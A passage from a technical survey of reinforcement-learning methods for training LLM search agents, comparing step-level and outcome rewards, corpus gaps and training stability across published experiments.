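The trained Qwen3-4B model is a better search agent than Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with it as the scorer than with plain PPO. Different models have learned different facts, so a passage that makes the correct answer much more likely under the scorer may not help the agent. In OASES, a fixed GPT-4o judge similarly did no better than no step rewards. Even with the shaping guarantee, a poor scorer can ruin a 500-step run.

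TIPS and IG-Search differ in how useful negative scores are. A version of TIPS that ignored falls in the correct answer's likelihood scored 35.2, below plain PPO, whereas IG-Search works best when it nearly ignores them. This may be because TIPS offsets a penalty later in the trajectory, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding searches, while a penalty in IG-Search is permanent.

### BiCAA and support for the next step

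Repeated evidence can raise the answer's likelihood, as the second Wundt search did. To give less credit to redundant searches, Huang and colleagues combine the likelihood gain with a backward-looking score. They measure how much likelier the agent's next action is with the current search in its context than without it. If $P_t^+$ and $P_t^-$ are the average per-token probabilities of that action in the two cases, the search gets the weight

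$$w_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{h_t}{\bar h},\,0.5,\,1.5\right), \qquad h_t = \frac{P_t^+}{P_t^-},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h_t$ over the trajectory. BiCAA multiplies positive likelihood gains by this weight and divides negative ones by it.

This helps with some first hops. A query about Britney Spears's birthplace is much more likely once the agent has read that Spears is the singer. If the first search had a likelihood gain of −0.39, the maximum weight of 1.5 would reduce the penalty to −0.26. But a gain of 0 stays at 0 whatever the weight. The backward-looking score also measures influence rather than quality, so a misleading passage that sends the agent after the wrong singer can score well by making the next query more likely.

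With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the Wikipedia copy, BiCAA's mean F1 is 53.0. It falls to 49.2 without the backward-looking score and to 48.5 with shuffled scores, so it matters which search gets which weight. BiCAA scores 7.3 points higher than IGPO with local retrieval, but Huang and colleagues copied all external baselines from other reports, so the 3.8-point difference within their own setup is a better estimate of what the backward-looking score adds.

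### SubSearch and rewards without the reference answer

Likelihood scores require a reference answer. *SubSearch*, by Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, rewards intermediate steps without one. The agent is prompted to split complex questions into up to three sub-questions, which are scored using an embedding model, a model that represents texts as vectors. One reward measures how similar each sub-question is to the passages it retrieved. Another is higher when the sub-questions together resemble the original question but differ from one another.

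For "Which bank has more branches, China CITIC Bank or UniCredit?", two questions about the banks' branch numbers would score well on both intermediate rewards. Neither reward checks whether a passage contains the number. The final reward still uses exact match, and the intermediate rewards count only when the answer is wrong. SubSearch combines these rewards into one per rollout, so a good search gets no more credit than a bad one in the same rollout.

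For the 3-billion-parameter base model, the seven published exact-match (EM) scores average 36.7, compared with 31.2 for Search-R1 and 32.2 for an agent trained to decompose questions with EM as its answer reward. The prompt to decompose therefore adds about 1 point, and the intermediate rewards add about 4.5. About 13 questions in Bamboogle account for more than a third of those 4.5 points, while the score on MuSiQue, which consists entirely of composed questions, rises by only 0.2.

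The rewards also suit some questions better than others. Petcu and colleagues compared them separately after 400 training steps. Rewarding similarity to the retrieved passages raised the score on HotpotQA from 30.5 to 35.6 but lowered it on Natural Questions, where decomposition is rarely needed, from 44.3 to 42.0. With the instruction-tuned model, SubSearch averages 30.3, about three points below the matching Search-R1 agent.

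## A controlled test of methods that need no teacher

Most of the step-level methods described so far score a few points higher than outcome reward, but the agents being compared often also differed in their training questions, search engine or number of rollouts. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, published in May 2026, Zhao, Ding and colleagues removed most of these differences by training four methods in one codebase on the same 9,000 questions. Plain outcome reward scored highest in three of five settings, and a gap in the usual document collection often affected scores more than the choice of method.

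### The set-up

Zhao and colleagues tested four methods that need a reference answer but no teacher, judge or annotated evidence. In this test, Search-R1 uses GRPO and rewards only the final answer. GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same state, and IGPO also rewards each search for how much it raises the likelihood of the reference answer. Ji and colleagues designed the fourth method, Tree-GRPO, to branch rollouts at random points. Zhao and colleagues did not test StepSearch or ReasonRAG, which use GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether its help would have beaten the outcome reward.

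Each agent made one pass over the questions in about 280 batches of 32, with eight rollouts per question. It could search up to four times. The agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia because web search would have cost too much for a study of this size.

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base, so the results may not hold for models above 8 billion parameters. They also varied how the agent calls the search engine. In the Search-R1 format, it writes one query per turn between a pair of markers. In the Hermes format, it writes a structured function call, which can contain several queries and set how many documents to return. They tested five of the six combinations of model and format.

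Each method still had its own learning rate, chosen to prevent training from collapsing. IGPO and Search-R1 also use different final rewards, F1 and exact match respectively. Jayadas and colleagues found that this choice alone can change how well a small agent learns.

The test questions come from 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, PopQA and Bamboogle. The published averages match a test that weights every question equally, with 1,000 questions from each of the first four sets and all 125 from Bamboogle. Bamboogle therefore makes up 3% of the average, so its noise matters much less here than in most of the averages cited earlier.

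### Where outcome reward leads

With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, Search-R1 averaged 49.49 EM, IGPO 49.12, GiGPO 47.23 and Tree-GRPO 44.63. TreePS-RAG had also found GiGPO about 4 points behind Search-R1 on this model.

IGPO's results varied the most between settings. It nearly tied for first when the model was Qwen3-8B, but scored only 29.70 in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Zhao and colleagues argue that a step-level rule builds in an assumption about what good searching looks like. The stronger the rule, the more it pushes the agent towards one pattern of searching, sometimes making its answers worse. In IGPO, the likelihood gains determine the whole update when the final answer earns little or no reward. A base model probably fails more often early in training, which would give these gains more influence.

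The conditions may not have suited IGPO either. Compared with its original tests, it had half as many rollouts, fewer turns and a local collection instead of Google search. Liang and colleagues left IGPO out of their main comparison because of differences like these.

Each score seems to rest on a single training run, since Zhao and colleagues report about 100 runs in total for nearly 90 combinations of method and settings. Each run took between 3 and 50 hours on eight H200 GPUs, with another eight serving the document collection, so repeating them all would have taken a lot of computing time. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, averaged their household and shopping results for GiGPO over three seeds. The standard deviation of their GRPO baseline on household tasks was 3.6 points for one model and 5.2 for another. Results on search tasks may vary less, but Search-R1's 0.4-point lead over IGPO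 with Qwen3-8B could easily be chance.

A test of batch size partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues kept each update at 16 questions but varied how many questions they collected rollouts for before updating. With a batch of 512 questions, the last update on each batch uses rollouts from a version of the model 31 updates old. The table gives average EM.

| Model and batch size | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
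|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 64 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128 | 48.7 | 42.6 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 256 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, 512 | 43.1 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 32 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 64 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 128 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 40.5 |
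| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 256 | 40.5 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 512 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 39.7 |

With Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 comes first at all five batch sizes, so one lucky run cannot explain its lead. Its mean over those sizes is 2.8 points above that of IGPO, the next best. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which used the Search-R1 format, Search-R1 comes first at only two sizes, and its mean is 0.7 points above GiGPO's.

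The table also shows that a single comparison is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Search-R1 gains 5.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the batch grows from 32 to 64, far more than the 1.4 and 1.7 points that TreePS-RAG gained in its matched runs. With Qwen3-8B, Tree-GRPO ranks last at a batch size of 32 and second at 512, because the other methods lose much more as their rollouts get older.

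### Training questions without evidence

Nearly all the agents in this literature search the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues checked it against the question sets' annotations and found that 295,331 supporting documents were missing. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, or 37%, lacked at least some of their evidence.

Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once during training, so some of the outcome reward went to guesses from memory. For this reason, *Search-G1* (2026) objects to rewarding only final correctness. Its 3-billion-parameter starting model could answer 14% of a sample of Natural Questions without searching.

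GRPO gives a correct rollout a larger advantage when fewer rollouts for the same question are correct. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.47, but if four are correct, each gets +0.94. GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces whatever the agent did when it guessed right on a question it can hardly ever answer.

However, 1,697 is an upper limit on the number of questions where answers from memory earned reward. An agent can also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, and with eight attempts it will almost always be right at least once. Other answers may appear in articles that the annotators did not list.

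To measure the damage caused by the missing documents, Zhao and colleagues added them to the corpus and released the repaired version on Hugging Face. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on the original and repaired corpora and tested every agent on both.

| Trained on, tested on | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 36.2 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Old, repaired | 43.7 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 42.6 |
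| Repaired, old | 39.9 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 35.6 |
| Repaired, repaired | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |

When tested with the repaired corpus, methods score between 2.1 points (Tree-GRPO) and 5.8 points (Search-R1) higher if they were also trained on it instead of the old one. The ranking also changes, with GiGPO first after training on the old corpus but third after training on the repaired one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that repairing the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. This is clearly true of agents trained on the old corpus, which all score within 1.5 points of one another. After the repair, though, the methods are up to 4.9 points apart, which is more than GiGPO and Tree-GRPO gained from training on the repaired corpus (3.1 and 2.1 points). The missing evidence seems to have lowered all the methods' scores and hidden real differences between them.

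On the old test corpus, agents trained on the repaired corpus still score 4.1 points higher with IGPO and 3.7 higher with Search-R1, but only 0.9 higher with GiGPO and 0.2 lower with Tree-GRPO. The IGPO and Search-R1 agents therefore seem to have learned to search better, and not just to have benefited from an easier test.

The test corpus has an even larger effect, mostly on one dataset. The Search-R1 agent trained on the repaired corpus scores 70.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA when it searches that corpus and 46.0 when it searches the old one. HotpotQA and MuSiQue scores change by 7.2 and 5.6 points and PopQA by 2.6, while the Bamboogle score is 2 points lower with the repaired corpus. Anyone comparing 2WikiMultihopQA scores across papers should therefore first check which corpus the agents searched.

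Zhao and colleagues tested another eight runs on the repaired corpus, and the results suggest why training improved. This time the training corpus made almost no difference. Search-R1 scored 45.8 after training on the repaired corpus and 46.1 after training on the old one, and the other methods' scores changed by about a point or less. These runs appear to have left out the 3,321 questions without evidence. If so, dropping those questions improves training on the old corpus by 1.7 to 4.2 points, even though the agent trains on over a third fewer questions. On the repaired corpus, where these questions have evidence, including them adds 0.6 to 3.7 points. A team that has to use the old corpus could get much of the benefit by removing the questions without evidence from its training set.

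Whether a corpus should contain all the gold evidence depends on whether it is used for testing or training. *Covering the Unseen* (2026), a study of passage selection, treats guaranteed evidence as an unfair advantage. Its main tests use a million passages, including all the gold ones, but as a check it also uses the full 2018 collection of 21 million passages with no evidence added. With the full collection, the share of gold passages that appeared in the top 200 results fell from 91.7% to 71.4% on HotpotQA and from 90.3% to 68.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA, partly because there were more competing passages. An incomplete collection may be more realistic for testing, since real search engines also lack documents, but in training it rewards the model for guessing when evidence is missing.

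This problem remains even when methods are compared under the same conditions. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares its own method with StepSearch, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO using the same training data and retrieval pipeline, but the pipeline searches the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If many of the training questions lack evidence there, the comparison could understate how much the methods differ.

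### How each credit rule changes the searches

Zhao and colleagues also examined whether training taught the agents to write better queries. They ran the trained Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 unused questions with annotated evidence. At every step, they also gave the search history to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. They compared the search results from the two models' queries by recall, the share of supporting documents found, and by overlap with earlier results. The table also shows the average number of search turns on the five test sets.

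| Method | Search turns | Recall compared with untrained model | Overlap compared with untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.62 | almost 10 points higher | higher |
| Search-R1 | 1.72 | 4.5 points lower | lower |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.07 | 2.8 points lower | higher |
| IGPO | 2.99 | 0.5 points lower | higher |

Three of the four methods made the agent's queries slightly worse at finding evidence. Search-R1 still has the best average EM, so part of its improvement must come from other skills, such as looking for different documents after a failed search, or reading the results and deciding when to answer.

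GiGPO's agent writes the best queries but stops early. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the discount, which gives higher returns to actions near the end of a trajectory. Feng and colleagues use the example of a shopping site, where an agent that clicks the wrong item and goes back should get less credit for that click than for the right one. But in a multi-hop search, an extra step may be necessary.

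Because of how GiGPO normalises returns, a small discount can have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts on a question answer correctly, four after one search and four after two. Plain GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the first queries have returns of 0.95 and 0.90. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns these into step advantages of +0.94 and −0.94, the same values as if the four longer rollouts had failed. Feng and colleagues also tested a version without this division, which would keep the difference small, but the formula Zhao and colleagues give includes the division.

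The recall figure may make GiGPO look somewhat better than it is. These agents used the Hermes format, so they could put several queries into one turn and ask for more documents. Because the discount applies per turn, an agent could learn to search more within each turn instead of writing better queries. Counting the queries and documents in each turn would show whether this happened.

IGPO's agent does the opposite and keeps searching. Zhao and colleagues explain that on questions with wrong answers, the likelihood gains dominate the update and push the agent to search more. Because IGPO normalises the gains, this can happen only if the gains from the extra searches exceed the group's average. The number of searches seems to be fixed, since the agent averaged 3.00 whether the test allowed 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns. It apparently searches three times even on PopQA's single-hop questions.

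But other IGPO runs did not show this redundant searching. With batches of 64 or more, the IGPO agents averaged about 1.5 searches, and the agent trained on the old corpus averaged 1.7. GiGPO's count stayed between 1.3 and 1.6 in all the matching runs. For this model, the evidence therefore strongly supports a link between GiGPO's discount and low search counts, whereas IGPO's redundant searching may occur only in certain runs.

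Tree-GRPO compares whole branches and neither discounts later steps nor rewards individual searches. Zhao and colleagues think this explains why it makes a moderate number of searches. Search-R1 has no rule about steps, and its agent was the only one that repeated earlier results less than the untrained model would have. An outcome reward does not penalise repetition directly, but with at most four turns, an agent that wastes one on documents it has already seen is less likely to find the answer.

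### Larger search budgets

Four turns are enough for most of these questions, so Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B agents with limits of up to 32 turns. The table shows average EM with the same turn limit in training and testing.

| Turns allowed | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| 8 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| 16 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
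| 32 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 44.9 | 44.3 |

Raising the turn limit from 4 to 32 lowers the scores of Search-R1, GiGPO and IGPO by 4 to 6 points and leaves Tree-GRPO's about the same. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that training on long trajectories is unstable. They add that agents can solve almost all standard multi-hop questions within eight searches, so deeper searching can do little to improve scores on these benchmarks.

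Search-R1 leads only with the four-turn budget. At each larger budget, at least two step-level methods score higher. This is consistent with step credit becoming more useful as trajectories get longer, because a single final reward then has to cover more decisions. However, the evidence is thin, because Search-R1 does worse with 16 turns than with either 8 or 32, and the only obvious cause is variation between runs.

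Giving an agent more turns in testing than it had in training raises its score by half a point at most, but giving it fewer can lower it sharply. The score of the Search-R1 agent trained with eight turns falls from 44.3 to 21.0 when the test allows only four. This agent normally searches four times, so it often runs out of turns before it can answer. GiGPO's agent rarely searches more than twice, and its score does not drop.

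### When training collapses

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for about 700 batches of 64 questions. They used either 9,000 questions five times, 15,000 three times or 45,000 once. With the two smaller sets, at least one method collapsed in the second half of training. With 45,000 questions, the curves for Search-R1 and GiGPO were smoother. Most agents reached their best score in the first half of training and then got worse.

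Zhao and colleagues conclude that more varied questions make training more stable but do not raise the final score if one picks the best checkpoint on a validation set. Search-R1's score falls slightly as the number of questions grows, from 46.3 to 45.2 to 43.3. But IGPO scores 14.6 with 9,000 questions and about 39 with the larger sets, so picking the best checkpoint does not always make up for a bad training run.

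Some of the best checkpoints may come from very early in training. The released Qwen2.5-7B-Base agents listed under the account zhaoyibo come from steps ranging from 20 to 281. The GiGPO agent for the Hermes format comes from step 20, when it would have trained on only 640 questions at the standard batch size. If the team released the checkpoints behind its published scores, some of those scores measure how well a method performs before it becomes unstable, rather than how much an agent can learn from it over a full run.

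Agents can also collapse by giving up searching altogether. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) followed a multi-agent system whose searching agent learned only from final answers.

| Training step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 27.0 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| Runs without a search | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs with a final answer | 64.8% | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

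At step 300, half of the runs ended without an answer and received no reward. Skipping the search made the system finish almost every time, which may be why it stopped searching, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. The final system never searched in 20,000 test runs.

More rollouts do not necessarily prevent this. Ji and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter agents with 3,072 rollouts per update. Han and colleagues examined the released training logs and found that, by the end of training, the agent trained with plain GRPO made no valid searches and the one trained with Tree-GRPO made one valid search per rollout. Zhao and colleagues' outcome-trained agents, which started from much larger models, kept searching in every reported run.

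## A controlled test of what evidence annotations add

None of the four methods that Zhao and colleagues compared uses annotated evidence. Two other studies tested whether a reward for finding evidence improves on outcome reward. The first found almost no benefit, and the second found a gain of about three points, most of which did not require annotations.

### A retrieval bonus that did not help

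*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), from the Search-R1 team, was an early test of a simple retrieval reward. The experiments used Qwen2.5 base models trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A correct answer in the right format earned 1. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2 for the 3B model and 0.4 for the 7B model, plus 0.1 if any retrieved passage contained the reference answer. The table gives mean EM over seven datasets.

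| Model and algorithm | No retrieval bonus | Retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

With PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model did even worse with a larger bonus. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already trains the model to write good queries, because the model tends to answer correctly when its search finds the answer.

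The design of the bonus may be another reason. At the largest setting tested, 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter agent would get a reward of 0.9 for a wrong answer if its passages contained the right one. That leaves little incentive to read the passages carefully. The agent also gets no bonus for finding the first document of a two-hop question, unless that document happens to contain the final answer.

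The format bonus made a much bigger difference. With PPO, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's mean from 30.3 to 38.9, its MuSiQue score from 4.9 to 15.0 and its Bamboogle score from 8.8 to 32.3. This agent averages 30.8 on the four multi-hop sets, while StepSearch, which trains the same base model with document rewards, averages 29.4. The small model therefore seemed unable to chain searches partly because it didn't follow the format. StepSearch also withholds the answer reward when the format is wrong, which may explain some of its lead over the original Search-R1.

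### Questions built from known facts

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from BiCAA's, tested several retrieval rewards on the same questions. A program built these questions from pairs of entities that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and have a relation in Wikidata. It joined the relations into chains, much as Trivedi and colleagues did for MuSiQue, or into intersections, such as the one university that two people both attended.

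The program records each sub-question, its answer, the passages that support it and the earlier answers it depends on. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is used only to replace each starting entity's name with a description. In one question, the historian Robert A. Rosenstone appears as a scholar of history and visual media. Templates supply the rest of the wording, so every question begins "What is the name of". Luna therefore has much less influence on the training signal than GPT-4o has in StepSearch or ReasonRAG.

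The training set has 14,000 questions, of which 11,500 have two to four hops. The collection that the agent searches contains all the annotated passages. This avoids the problem that Zhao and colleagues found with the usual Wikipedia copy, which was missing evidence.

Evidence records built by a program may work about as well as records annotated by people. Han and colleagues built such records by following links between Wikipedia articles and having a small model write a question for each chain of articles. They trained four models on these questions and, separately, on HotpotQA with its human annotations. Mean EM differed by at most 1.6 points for any model, and neither kind of evidence was consistently better.

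### Three measures of progress

Huang and colleagues compared three signals. Evidence coverage is the share of sub-questions whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved so far. If a question has the set of sub-questions $V$, and $c_v(t)$ is 1 once the agent has all the passages for sub-question $v$ and 0 before that, then coverage after search $t$ is

$$\phi(t) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} c_v(t).$$

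The program checks whether a retrieved passage comes from the annotated paragraph and includes the start of the answer. This test is stricter than the word similarity that StepSearch uses.

The second signal, coverage with prerequisites, counts a sub-question only once the agent has also found the evidence for every sub-question it depends on. The third, answer match, is 0 until a retrieved document contains the reference answer and 1 from then on. Answer match requires no annotations, so comparing it with coverage shows what the annotations add.

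In each case, the reward for a search is the increase in $\phi$ it causes, $e_t = \phi(t) - \phi(t-1)$. For coverage, this is the evidence gain. Repeating an earlier search adds no reward, but it isn't penalized as it is in StepSearch.

Suppose a question has three steps, A, B and C, where B depends on A and C depends on B. The first search returns the passages for A and C, and the second returns the passage for B.

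| Signal | Earned by search 1 | Earned by search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Answer match | 1 | 0 |

Something similar happened in training with a question asking for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent's first search returned a passage about the king, Naratheinkha, and one that placed Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but not the annotated passage stating that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage was 2/3, but only 1/3 counting prerequisites, because the agent had no evidence yet that Narathu's dynasty was relevant.

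Each of the three signals adds up to 1 over the whole chain. They differ in which search gets the credit, and this matters only if the training algorithm treats the searches separately.

### Two ways to pay for a search

The simpler method adds the credit for all searches to the trajectory's reward. If $r_i$ is the F1 of the final answer, rollout $i$ has the reward

$$R_i = r_i + 0.25\sum_t e_{i,t},$$

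and GRPO gives every token the agent wrote the resulting advantage. A completely wrong answer earns at most 0.25 and a correct one at least 1, so this bonus cannot make a wrong answer nearly as good as a right one. Correct answers can earn it too, unlike in the earlier study, so an answer with evidence ranks above a lucky guess.

The alternative is local credit, which goes only to the query that earned it. The program compares $e_{i,t}$ with the credit of the other rollouts' searches at the same position and standardises it as GRPO does with rewards, giving $z_{i,t}$. If $A_i$ is the ordinary outcome advantage, each token of the query gets

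$$A_i + 0.5\,\frac{L}{n}\,z_{i,t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the query, and $L$ is the number in the whole tool call, which also includes the function name and some punctuation. All other tokens keep $A_i$.

The difference is clearest where outcome reward works badly. An example is a group of five rollouts on the fragrance question, which has two sub-questions. Two rollouts find the passage about Spears with their first search. One of them then finds the birthplace and answers correctly, while the other gets the birthplace wrong. The remaining three search, find neither passage and fail. If the query makes up a third of the tool call, the first query in each rollout gets the following advantage.

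| Rollout | Outcome only | Coverage added to the trajectory | Local coverage credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.79 | +1.78 | +3.43 |
| Found Spears, then failed | −0.45 | −0.27 | +1.20 |
| Found nothing | −0.45 | −0.50 | −1.54 |

Adding coverage to the trajectory's reward reduces the penalty on the good query in the second rollout, but training still makes that query less likely. Local credit makes the query more likely, while the wrong final answer still gets −0.45.

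If all five rollouts fail and only one finds Spears, adding coverage to the trajectory reward gives every token in that rollout an advantage of +1.79, including its wrong answer. The weight of 0.25 has practically no effect here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Local credit again reinforces only the query.

The two methods also differ in strength, since local credit changes the query's advantage far more in this example. Huang and colleagues leave matching the strength of the updates to future work. Local credit also grows with the length of the tool call, so a successful long query receives more in total than a successful short one. Liang and colleagues found that a similar incentive led IG-Search's agent to write needlessly long queries.

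### How much of the gain needs annotations

Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each combination of signal and method. They tested on 512 questions from each of six benchmarks and all 125 from Bamboogle, weighting every question equally. The table gives mean F1.

| Training | Multi-hop | Single-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.26 | 56.65 | 51.25 |
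| Answer match, added to trajectory | 48.38 | 57.28 | 52.66 |
| Coverage, added to trajectory | 48.40 | 57.22 | 52.64 |
| Coverage with prerequisites, added to trajectory | 48.05 | 57.99 | 52.82 |
| Answer match, local | 49.33 | 58.03 | 53.51 |
| Coverage, local | 51.07 | 57.88 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites, local | 49.37 | 56.84 | 52.96 |

Adding local coverage credit to outcome reward raises the score by 3.09 points. Adding local answer match, which uses no annotations, raises it by 2.26. The annotations therefore account for 0.83 points, about a quarter of the gain. The split is almost the same in EM, where the annotations account for 0.81 of the 3.41 points gained.

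Annotations matter more on multi-hop questions, where local coverage gains 4.81 points and local answer match gains 3.07. The annotations therefore add 1.74 points, over a third of local coverage's gain. This is expected, because answer match usually gives no credit for finding an intermediate fact. On single-hop questions, where the answer is the only fact to find, coverage does slightly worse than answer match.

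Most of the benefit from annotations comes from 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), where local coverage beats local answer match by 3.6 points. Coverage is also ahead by 1.6 points on MuSiQue and 2.9 on Bamboogle (about four questions), but 0.2 behind on HotpotQA. Without 2Wiki, the annotations add 0.3 points over the remaining six sets and 0.9 over the remaining multi-hop questions. Like the training questions, 2Wiki's questions come from Wikidata relations and templates, so coverage may help most on questions that resemble those the agent trained on.

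When the bonus goes to the whole trajectory, rewarding coverage and rewarding answer match give the same score, so the annotations add nothing. This may be different for weaker agents with fewer rollouts. Han and colleagues added coverage to the trajectory's reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rarely found a correct answer to learn from. Its mean F1 rose from 22.4 to 26.0, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 1.4 here.

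### Other evidence for local credit

Local credit beats the trajectory bonus with all three signals, by 1.7 points for coverage, 0.9 for answer match and 0.1 for coverage with prerequisites. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, also found that crediting each turn separately works better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO to search once and then answer. It scored 33.5 EM when the search rewards went to the whole trajectory and 50.1 when the search turn received them separately.

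This 16.6-point difference is probably not typical. With outcome reward alone, the same agent stopped searching and scored 0, so the setup was unusually unstable. The per-turn version of GRPO also assumes every rollout has the same number of turns, and the number of rollouts it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns.

For longer searches, Wei and colleagues used PPO and tested on the usual seven datasets. Outcome reward averaged 43.2 EM, and separate rewards for each turn averaged 44.7. They compare this with the 41.9 that Jin and colleagues got by adding a retrieval bonus to the trajectory reward. But Jin and colleagues based their bonus on a string match, while Wei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, to judge each turn, so the two methods differ in both the signal and where they assign credit. The 1.5-point gain over outcome reward also includes any contribution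 from the larger model.

### What happens when the credit is shuffled

Huang and colleagues tested whether local credit has to go to the right query. They calculated the local credits, then shuffled them among searches at the same position in different rollouts. On the fragrance question, a query that found nothing might get the credit for finding Spears. Shuffling keeps the amount of credit the same, so this test avoids the difference in strength between local credit and the trajectory bonus. Another version gave local credit only to groups of rollouts whose answers all had the same F1, and a third only to groups whose F1 scores differed. The table gives mean F1 over all benchmarks.

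| Local credit | Coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| For the right query, in all groups | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Shuffled among rollouts | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Only in groups with different outcomes | 54.02 | 52.07 |
| Only in groups with tied outcomes | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| None (outcome reward only) | 51.25 | 51.25 |

Shuffling lowers the score by 2.1 points for coverage and 3.1 for answer match. The loss is much larger on multi-hop questions (3.7 and 4.8 points) than on single-hop ones (0.4 and 1.4), as we would expect if the benefit comes from telling good searches from bad ones within a longer run.

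The result differs from Zhao, Chen and colleagues' test on household chores, where shuffled step values did almost as well as correct ones. Those values came from a few noisy continuations, whereas the ones here come directly from what the search returned.

### Could the difference be noise?

The shuffled versions also show roughly how much scores vary by chance. A random shuffle breaks the link between a query and its credit, so on average the local credit should teach the agent almost nothing about which queries are good. Yet shuffled coverage scored about 1 point above outcome reward, and shuffled answer match scored about 0.9 below it. Huang and colleagues take the first result as a sign that coverage keeps some of its benefit even when shuffled. That seems unlikely, and a simpler explanation is that two runs with equally uninformative credit can end up nearly 2 points apart.

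The prerequisite rule points the same way. It changed the coverage score at some point in only 310 of 7,680 sampled training trajectories, or 4%. Because the program compares rollouts within a group, those trajectories could have affected the credit in up to a fifth of groups. Still, the rule lowered the local score by 1.4 points, which is a lot for a change that seldom applies. Huang and colleagues conclude that crediting evidence as soon as the agent finds it is better, but a second run might not show the same difference.

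They report one score for each version, with no repeated runs. Jayadas and colleagues repeated their runs with a 0.8-billion-parameter agent and found that the same reward gave average EM scores 3.0 to 5.2 points apart across three seeds. A 4-billion-parameter model may well be more stable, but the test questions also add some noise. The difference between two scores on 3,197 questions can have a standard error of up to about 1.2 points.

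The 0.83-point gain from annotations could therefore easily be due to chance. The overall benefit of retrieval rewards is better supported, because all six versions in the main comparison beat outcome reward. However, all six gains are measured against the same outcome-only run, so they would all be inflated if that run scored low by chance.

Huang and colleagues used one model size, one retriever and one weight for each way of adding credit. They chose the weight of 0.25 by checking on saved trajectories that the bonus rarely changed which of two rollouts ranked higher. They did not tune it for the best score, so a different weight might narrow the gap between the two methods. They also used the seven benchmarks to make decisions during development, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic for the versions they favoured.

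### Groups where every answer scores the same

Local coverage credit keeps nearly all of its benefit when it is applied only to groups whose rollouts differ in outcome, gaining 2.8 points instead of 3.1. When applied only to tied groups, it gains 0.8 points. Answer match has a similar pattern, with almost no gain from tied groups alone. This is surprising because outcome reward gives no signal when every rollout in a group fails, so evidence rewards might be expected to help most there.

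A sample of saved rollouts suggests why. Answer scores were tied in 332 of 768 groups, and in 183 of those every answer scored 0. The rollouts differed in how much evidence they had found, counted with prerequisites, in only 35 of the 183. Answer match also separated the rollouts in only 35. So when all five rollouts fail, they have usually made equal progress, often probably none, and a retrieval reward cannot distinguish better searches from worse ones.

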